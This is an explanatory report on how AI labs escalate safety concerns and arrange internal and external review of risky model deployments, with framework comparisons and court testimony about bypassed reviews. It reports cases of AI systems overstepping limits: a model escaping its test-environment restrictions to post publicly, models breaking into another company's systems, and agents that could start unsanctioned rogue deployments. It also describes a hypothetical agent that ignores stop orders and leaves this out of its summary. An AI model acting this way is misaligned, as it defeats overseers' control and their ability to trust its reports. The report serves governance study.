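# Internal escalation and external review of risky deployments inside AI labs

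## How a safety concern travels from discovery to decision

A concern about a risky AI model can reach the people who decide whether to deploy it through two main routes, internal escalation and external review. Escalation means passing the concern to someone with more authority to act on it, for example when an engineer tells a manager, who then tells an executive. External review means having outsiders test the model, check the company's reasoning or give advice.

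Internal escalation and external review matter most at the frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Lawmakers have tended to use computing power instead. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, explains that California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have stricter duties.

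Deployment means putting a model into use, either outside the company (release) or inside it (internal use). Staff may rely on a model for serious work before launch day, which is when many people assume deployment begins.

### What developers test before a deployment

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, illustrates the range of risks developers test for. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It also tested how well the model can hack, how much it can speed up AI research, how it handles harmful requests, and whether it shows signs of acting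 against the wishes of its users or developer.

The company then compares the results with thresholds in its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before deployment. This comparison takes judgement. Two chemistry experts who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a score of zero. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds, but applied the protections for that threshold.

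Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It also periodically publishes a risk report, in which it argues, with evidence, how much risk all its models pose together. So a safety concern may be about a single test result or about the larger argument that uses it.

### Why internal use can carry risk before any release

Companies often use a new model internally for weeks or months before the public sees it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

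In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the nonprofit evaluator METR named three dangers that can arise before a model's release: someone may steal the model, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research. METR argued that pre-release tests do little about these dangers if internal use has already begun. It still thought such tests necessary, but also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

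The internal version of a model can also be riskier than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff sometimes use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to change code or launch training runs. Outsiders get few signals when something goes wrong, because no customers or independent researchers are using the system and able to report problems.

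OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. During one internal evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions on its test environment and posted results to a public site. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring, then restored limited use.

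Some developers have since started doing part of the checking earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which had to be finished before internal use could begin. According to the card, a period of restricted use followed before more staff could run the model as a coding agent.

### Who knows what, and who can decide

Companies divide the work differently, but the same people turn up in most accounts. The table gives the usual arrangement.

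| Who | What they know | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Team building the model | Its training, known faults and launch schedule | What to fix, and when to call the model ready |
| Safety researchers | Test results, odd behaviour in the logs, gaps in the tests | What to investigate and whether to object; seldom whether to launch |
| Review body, an internal group that examines planned deployments | What the teams put in front of it | A recommendation or an approval, depending on the company |
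| Executives | Summaries of the above, plus money, customers and rivals | Launch, delay or restriction; whether to call in outsiders |
| Board | Mostly what executives bring to it | Who runs the company, and any matter it chooses to take up |
| External evaluators | What the developer lets them see, plus experience with other developers' models | Their own findings and, within their contract, what to publish |
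| Outside advisers | The briefing they receive | What to recommend |
| Government testers | What the developer lets them see, sometimes with security knowledge that companies lack | What to report back; the launch usually remains the developer's choice |

An external evaluator, such as METR, is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Government testers do similar work, and the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have made fixes in response to problems these two found before release.

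Those in the table's first two rows have most of the detailed knowledge, while executives and, sometimes, the review body can delay a launch. These decision-makers are also responsible for revenue and speed. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Outsiders have a weaker conflict of interest, but they depend on the developer for nearly everything they see.

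### Four kinds of external review

A company that says "outside experts reviewed the model" could mean any of four quite different things.

The most familiar form of external review is testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the group Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Testers can report what a model did under their conditions, but it is harder to tell how far those results carry over to ordinary use. This may be getting harder still, because both 5.2 versions said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated.

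Reviewing a developer's risk report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper, because the reviewer can assess the argument without access to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. A reviewer would ask whether the incidents justify that increase or a larger one. This kind of review is weaker at catching risks that the report omits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes a warning that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, cannot rule out unknown risks and may create false confidence.

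An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. To check, for example, whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, and ran them before launch, auditors need records and staff interviews. A company could fail such an audit even though its model is harmless, or pass with a dangerous model if the standard is poor.

Finally, an outsider may advise a company to go ahead, wait, or go ahead on certain terms, and may do so without running any tests. In practice, companies blend the roles. Anthropic writes that external evaluators' input "contributes" to its launch decisions, which leaves open whether anyone asked them if the model should launch and how much their answer counted.

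Some projects fit none of these neatly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR then wrote its own assessment of the risk from internal AI agents, whereas a reviewer would have commented on the company's assessment. It concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust. The project went well beyond testing one model, but it was less than an audit because any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and METR said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Another arrangement is the embedded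 assessment, in which evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

### Seven steps, and how a concern can stop at each

A safety concern goes through up to seven steps between discovery and decision. Someone notices a problem and raises it, and it reaches a person with authority. The company then consults outsiders, gives them access, receives their advice and responds. Many concerns need only the first three steps and a response, and some start outside the company. For example, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment, an incident that Anthropic rated as low severity.

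In a hypothetical case, Ines is a safety researcher at a developer that plans to give a new coding agent to all its engineers in two weeks, and to customers six weeks after that. Fifty engineers are already trying it. Reading the logs of about 3,000 sessions, she finds four in which the agent kept working after the user told it to stop, then didn't mention this in its summary. All four sessions ran overnight. The company's launch tests finish within an hour and show nothing wrong.

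A safety problem may go unnoticed because nobody kept the logs or had time to read them. When OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI did not know until a week later, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools.

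Ines has to decide whether what she saw is worth mentioning. Four cases could be a logging error. The launch team are her friends, they are tired, and nobody has asked her. If she waits for a fifth case, nobody else will hear about the concern. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of close teams censor their own doubts and explain away warnings together.

Ines writes to her manager, who cannot delay a launch. He passes her message up as one line in a weekly summary: "rare instruction-following errors in long sessions, fix in progress". The line is accurate, but no executive would stop a launch because of it. A concern can travel faster when it bears on a written threshold, but Ines has none to cite. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says the company had concluded the night before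 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming Astra model, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days.

A company can also shorten escalation by giving people close to the discovery the authority to stop the activity. Under the system OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts safety, security and research staff. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This helps with events the monitoring system detects, but it would do little for four odd summaries that only a person reading closely had noticed.

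Suppose the manager rewrites his line, the review body takes up the concern, and an executive has to decide whether to ask for outside review. There are ten days left, no contract is in place, and the executive may think the company already understands the fault. A lab can refuse even an outside tester it has an established relationship with. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report described in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, though the institute was among the testers of its successor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using independent evaluators, but Kodama and Chen note an exception for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Ines's company could argue that its agent qualifies.

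If the evaluators do come, they may see too little. If they get only the customer version for five working days, without the logs, they will probably run short tasks, find nothing, and write an honest report that doesn't help Ines. The EU code recommends at least 20 business days, with deeper access where security allows. Time can be tighter in practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) mentions "significant time constraints" on some testing before deployment.

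With the logs and enough time, the evaluators reproduce the fault twice. They have reason to word the finding cautiously, because two cases prove little about how often the fault happens and they would like the company to invite them back. METR was unusually open about this pressure. It wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected its process and some of its judgement calls, and that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Ines's evaluators might reasonably make similar choices and reduce her concern to a cautious sentence deep in an appendix, which might not arrive until the day after launch.

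The developer makes the final decision. It can delay the deployment, restrict the agent to short sessions, add monitoring, or go ahead as planned. Real companies have made significant changes at this point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company delayed parts of that model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that, after outsiders reported a way around the safeguards on an earlier model, the company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

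A developer may also read the outside evidence and disagree with it. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. METR's figure was for a different internal model, and its central estimate is just below two, so it does not show that Anthropic was wrong, but it does make it hard to defend being confident that the threshold was not crossed.

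Ines's executives could likewise accept every finding and still launch on the planned date. Some regulatory frameworks would at least require them to put their reasons for the customer release in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the European rules do this.

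## How internal review of a deployment is supposed to work

Whether Ines's executives could accept every finding and launch anyway depends partly on their company's written policies. Most frontier developers have a safety framework that sets out who assesses the model, who advises and who decides. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and the companies can amend them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic each meet that requirement with a separate document. OpenAI (2026) introduced its document for this purpose, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, and said that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The older documents describe more fully who decides what.

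### OpenAI's advisory group and the committee above it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have strong safeguards before it deploys a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

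At OpenAI, a review starts when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Technical staff write a capabilities report on what the model can do and, if it has crossed a threshold, a safeguards report on how well the protections work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the reports. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The chief executive, or someone they choose, approves or rejects the recommendation. The chief executive also appoints the group's members, so the group has little independence from the person it advises.

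The group also depends on whoever writes its reports. In a 2023 trial version of the framework, OpenAI gave that work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team the month before, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The stronger check is the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit business. When that business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change on conditions, one of which concerned the committee. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's, though he may attend the corporation's board meetings. The committee can order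 extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds. This power would suit a case like Ines's, since an agent that ignores an order to stop may not have crossed any threshold.

It is uncertain how far the 2025 text still describes OpenAI's practice. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The old thresholds still applied on September 1, when OpenAI named Astra as its first Critical model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use, and another when it moves from internal use to release. It said the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. In the 2025 text the group reviews every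 deployment the framework covers, so "may" could mean that the group now has a weaker role, or only that the new system has more checkpoints than the group needs to see.

Under the 2025 text, OpenAI should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the published thresholds have no separate rule for a model that only might be Critical, as Astra was for several weeks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its tougher security requirements and kept evaluating the model.

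### Anthropic's two signatures and its trust

Anthropic reviews risk mainly on a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A new release does not need a new risk report, and it needs a separate published analysis only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable than its predecessors.

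Internal experts draft the risk report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 appears, from its contents page, to include a review of one risk assessment that the company's own model, Claude, carried out. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any deployment that depends on it can go ahead.

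The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer approves deployments, checks that major contracts fit the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources, receives reports of possible breaches, and interprets the policy where it is unclear. This gives one person a lot of knowledge and authority, but the same person also interprets a rule, approves a launch under it, and hears complaints that the launch broke it. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably stand up to a chief executive more easily than an ordinary employee, though he has a large personal stake in the company's success.

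The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. The trust is an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust holds a special class of stock, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The share of the board it elects eventually grows to a majority, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside lawyers. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

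The trustees can choose directors, but that is a slow way to influence a launch two weeks away. In April 2026, Anthropic gave them a more immediate power by changing the policy so that they can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). They still cannot ordinarily stop a deployment.

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose. If the argument that this added danger is small plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. The requirement makes sense because every developer in a race can use its rivals' models to justify going ahead. But someone has to decide whether the argument played a "major" part, and the Responsible Scaling Officer is the one who interprets the policy.

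GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if every competitor at the frontier can make a strong argument that its own models are safe.

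Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the new version as depending on trust in Anthropic, since the company can change the contents at any time. He saw value in what he called veto points for the chief executive, the board and the trust, though those of the board and the trust apply only to the marginal-risk case. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, but Anthropic still issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026.

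*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its policy's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold does not require a pause. Anthropic instead plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish the findings subject to external review. Some further duties apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the same threshold. It is unclear whether any current Anthropic model qualifies, because the company based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, and it had written a day earlier that its newest model did not appear to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

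### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, starts with tests meant to give warning before a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a dangerous threshold. If a model reaches that level, staff write a safety case, and the company can release the model generally only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the case adequate. An earlier version, from February 2025, named several internal councils that might fill this role. Outsiders therefore know that some group must approve the release, but not always which group or how it votes.

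The other three companies publish less about how they decide. Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, the executives who run its AI governance programme, or their delegates, decide after receiving the test results and a recommendation. In Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team can approve a release, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. xAI's framework of August 2025 relies more on numerical limits. For example, a model could be deployed only if it lied less than half the time on one honesty test. xAI also said it intended to name a "risk owner" for each main risk, but did not describe a separate review body.

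| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published text | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3, September 2025 |
| What triggers a review | A deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold existing safeguards don't cover | The calendar, plus any significantly more capable or riskier model | Early-warning test results |
| Who writes the assessment | Technical staff | Internal experts | Technical staff |
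| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders | Internal and outside experts as needed |
| Who decides | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust too if marginal risk is a major argument | A corporate governance body |
| Who can override | The board, whose safety committee can halt a release | The board, through its ordinary authority over executives | Not specified |
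| If the company breaks the policy | Staff can report it; the company investigates and corrects | The same, plus quarterly updates to the board and a yearly outside check | No separate procedure |

### Advice, approval and the power to halt

Members of an advisory body such as OpenAI's can be blunt because someone else makes the decision, and everyone knows whom to blame if it goes badly. The body can also act fast. But an executive who dislikes its advice can reject it, and doing so has consequences for the executive only if other people find out. An advisory body therefore needs a written record that the board, and preferably the staff, can read.

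If a body's approval is required, as at Google DeepMind, an unconvinced reviewer can hold up the launch by doing nothing. An executive in a hurry then has to persuade the body, replace its members or argue that this launch doesn't need its approval. Pressure may therefore shift to the last two, which are harder to see from outside than a rejected recommendation. Required approval is also a weaker check when the people approving are the ones who want to launch. Anthropic's rule needs two signatures, but one is that of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and under the policy he is one of the two people who would normally have to reach that conclusion.

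OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a launch, which differs from both. A launch goes ahead unless the committee steps in, so the usefulness of this power depends on what the committee knows and when. If it heard about Ines's four sessions the night before release, it could legally stop the launch, but its members would have to overrule the whole company after a few hours' reading. Hearing three weeks earlier would let it ask for a longer test, which might make a halt unnecessary.

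Requiring approval from people who do not answer to the chief executive looks like the safest of these designs for a launch that could do severe harm, because a mistake or a missed email would delay the launch. But routine launches may also have to wait for busy people, who could start to approve them without reading the materials. None of the three leading developers' frameworks requires such approval for every major launch, though Anthropic's comes closest, in the marginal-risk case.

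### A minor update, a partner and a model that stays inside

A review can help only if somebody decides a deployment needs one. Suppose a company improves its agent a little every two weeks. Each change looks small, and the team making it says so. After six months, the agent may be far more capable than the last version anyone reviewed.

OpenAI's framework covers updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability, but such a jump is hard to notice without running the tests that the "minor" label lets a team skip. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a more mechanical rule, which required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure of both hardware and better methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements. The original policy had set the interval at three months, and Anthropic lengthened it because frequent deadlines were pushing teams to test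 often instead of well. The current policy keeps a regular report, which will eventually catch a long run of small changes, but Anthropic itself judges whether a release between reports is "significantly more capable". A fixed trigger alongside that judgement would be cruder but harder to argue away when a launch is close.

Deploying through a partner creates a different problem, because the developer may review a model carefully and another company may then put it into a product with different users and safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, tried to address this with a joint Deployment Safety Board, which predated the Preparedness Framework. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing. The board had members from both companies, who were meant to approve the most powerful models before either company deployed them. A launch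 by one company could therefore need the consent of people at the other, which none of the current frameworks provides for. But the board relied on product teams to bring it their plans, and Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without waiting for its approval.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including those with deployment partners. This could work well if the contract specifies which safeguards the partner must keep and who must approve changes. It's less useful if the partner changes its product a year later and nobody at Anthropic looks at the contract again.

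Internal use is the hardest of these cases, because there is no launch day to prompt a review. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only its staff use, but the protections vary with the type of risk. Before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking, the company must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The corresponding entry for a model rated High for self-improvement lists only security controls, even though such a model would do AI research inside the company. Elsewhere, the framework partly fills this gap by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for a highly autonomous model rated High in any category.

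Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start at the determination, so staff may already have been using the model for some time. The next risk report must also look back at any decision to deploy such a model internally and say whether it still seems reasonable. This makes a bad decision harder to hide but doesn't prevent one, and for that Anthropic relies on the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval and on an internal review before staff get a model. Its August risk report describes that review in about a page.

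Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said that Anthropic's separate legal framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, in a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's more detailed promises about internal models are in the document that is less likely to be legally enforced. Google DeepMind went further in 2025 by extending its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

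Ines's agent could get past most of these rules because it starts as an internal tool, the company could describe it as an update, and its fault is not on any list of dangerous abilities. She would need a reviewer with the authority to look at something simply because it seemed wrong.

### When a company breaks its own policy

OpenAI lets any employee report a possible breach of its framework, and promises to investigate and to correct any breach it confirms. Anthropic sets out more steps. Staff can report anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to take it to a board member. The company investigates, documents what it finds, and tells the board every quarter about all reports, including those it could not confirm. It must tell the board promptly if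 a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, and it may tell the public. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which would suit someone like Ines, who isn't yet sure.

About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside reviewer check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether the company's decisions were wise, and so could confirm that the right two people signed a risk report even if the report badly underestimated the risk.

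Neither company's framework sets a penalty for breaking its rules or requires the company to withdraw a model deployed in breach of them, so much depends on how managers respond to a confirmed breach. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the safety risk minimal. It responded to the late tests by clarifying the deadline and extending the testing interval from three months to six. The change may well have been sensible, because the extra three days had produced better tests. But when a company can rewrite a rule it has broken, outsiders need to know about the breach and the reason for the change, and Anthropic published both in this case.

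### An internal audit function that reports to the board

Almost everyone in these procedures works for the chief executive, which limits what the board hears. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a remedy used in older industries, internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, and senior managers do not direct their conclusions.

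Schuett builds on the standard three lines model. The first line is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks day to day. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which is independent of the other two and tells the board whether they are doing their jobs. A safety team or an advisory group belongs to the second line, so a company can have an excellent one and still have nobody to tell the board that executives keep ignoring it.

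At Ines's company, an auditor might take 30 safety concerns from the past year and follow each one upwards, comparing what the researcher wrote with what the executives read. The auditor would find that Ines's four sessions had become the line about "rare instruction-following errors", and could report to the board that summaries were removing information it needed. The auditor would not need to know whether the agent was dangerous. The auditor could also take 20 updates that skipped review because they were labelled minor, and check whether the label was fair.

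Schuett expects internal audit to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and offer whistleblowers someone to contact. He also acknowledges drawbacks. Audits add friction because researchers must answer questions and keep records while trying to meet a deadline. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their budget, their careers or the list of topics they examine. Auditors are only useful if they can recognise a bad practice, which is difficult when experts disagree about what good practice is. People who understand both auditing and frontier AI are scarce, and a developer might prefer to have them on its safety team.

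His case rests on how internal audit works in other companies, since no AI developer had tested it in a way that would show whether it prevents bad deployments. Microsoft does place its AI framework under an existing internal audit department, which is fairly easy for a large listed company. A younger developer could run a cheap trial by letting two experienced people see the safety records and report directly to the board for six months, then counting how many of their findings management had not already told the directors.

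## When internal review was bypassed, overruled or followed

Companies rarely publish what happens when a review procedure conflicts with a launch. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, largely because of a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, former executives and directors testified under oath about how OpenAI had reviewed its models.

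The jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). So the verdict didn't settle whether the testimony about safety reviews was true. Many witnesses also had something at stake. Altman was defending his job, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had founded a rival company. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had helped fire Altman as directors in November 2023 and left the board when he returned a few days later.

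Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper, because witnesses face cross-examination and can be prosecuted for lying. It is most reliable about what the witness saw or heard in person, but much of the testimony about OpenAI's reviews was second-hand.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The idea that a second group should approve releases is slightly older than OpenAI. In October 2015 Altman suggested to Musk that they start a Safety Board to act as a "second key", according to *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026), a list of trial exhibits. By 2022 the nearest equivalent was the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

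That year Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them and before the safety board had cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New Yorker based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. By that account, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice.

It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about it at the time, which seems to conflict with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps the advice came from more junior staff, or leaders thought Microsoft had dropped the plan. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which McCauley agreed that Altman's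 failure to disclose the test was one reason the directors fired him. That criticism is fair only if Altman knew about the test by then.

News reports also differ on which model was involved. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider story, reports that McCauley testified about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. In the deposition that Heath quotes, the India test and a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo are separate incidents. The story probably merged them, since GPT-4 Turbo came out about a year after the test.

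Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the company had not used GPT-4 in India, but Microsoft later confirmed that it had.

The safety board could not stop a deployment that nobody had brought to it for review, and Microsoft evidently had enough access to the model to start without OpenAI's agreement. A limited search test was probably not very dangerous, but Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in her testimony that the precedent mattered more than the risk from that particular model.

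David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, took a similar view of GPT-4 Turbo. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer said if Altman had released it without review, as Musk's lawyer alleged, the directors could not accept this even if the model proved safe. Their argument is persuasive because people who skip a review don't know what it would have found. If the test was as harmless as Microsoft presumably believed, the safety board could have approved it quickly.

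### The exemption that Murati checked

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerned the same safety board. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Murati said under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the board reviewed the model. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No".

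Murati shared screenshots about the matter with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director. He put them in a section about "Lying to Mira" in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Lawyers questioned him about it in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had little first-hand knowledge. He had never asked Kwon about it, didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

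Altman testified that he disagreed with the witnesses who depicted him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general denial doesn't explain the conversation with Murati. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or Kwon may have spoken less clearly to one of them than to the other. Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two accounts differed, but weaker evidence of why.

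It is also good evidence against the allegation that OpenAI released the model with no review. Murati was the executive who sent the model to the safety board, and she had no obvious reason to make OpenAI look more careful than it was.

Review nearly failed here because someone senior claimed an exemption and the process didn't require proof. Murati was able to catch the mistake because she knew Kwon, could ask him about it, and had the authority to send the model to the safety board whatever he said. An engineer who heard the same claim from the chief executive would probably have believed it. OpenAI could easily have fixed this by recognising an exemption only if the lawyer who granted it wrote to the safety board.

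### What OpenAI's directors heard about approvals

OpenAI's directors were responsible for keeping the company to its mission. McCauley testified that doing so depended on executives keeping them informed.

The directors came to believe that Altman was not doing so. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that several incidents had contributed to his firing, including the India test, the claimed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo, and his statement that the safety board had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements. She mostly answered "yes" to descriptions that a lawyer read to her, so her answers are better evidence of why the directors acted than of what Altman knew.

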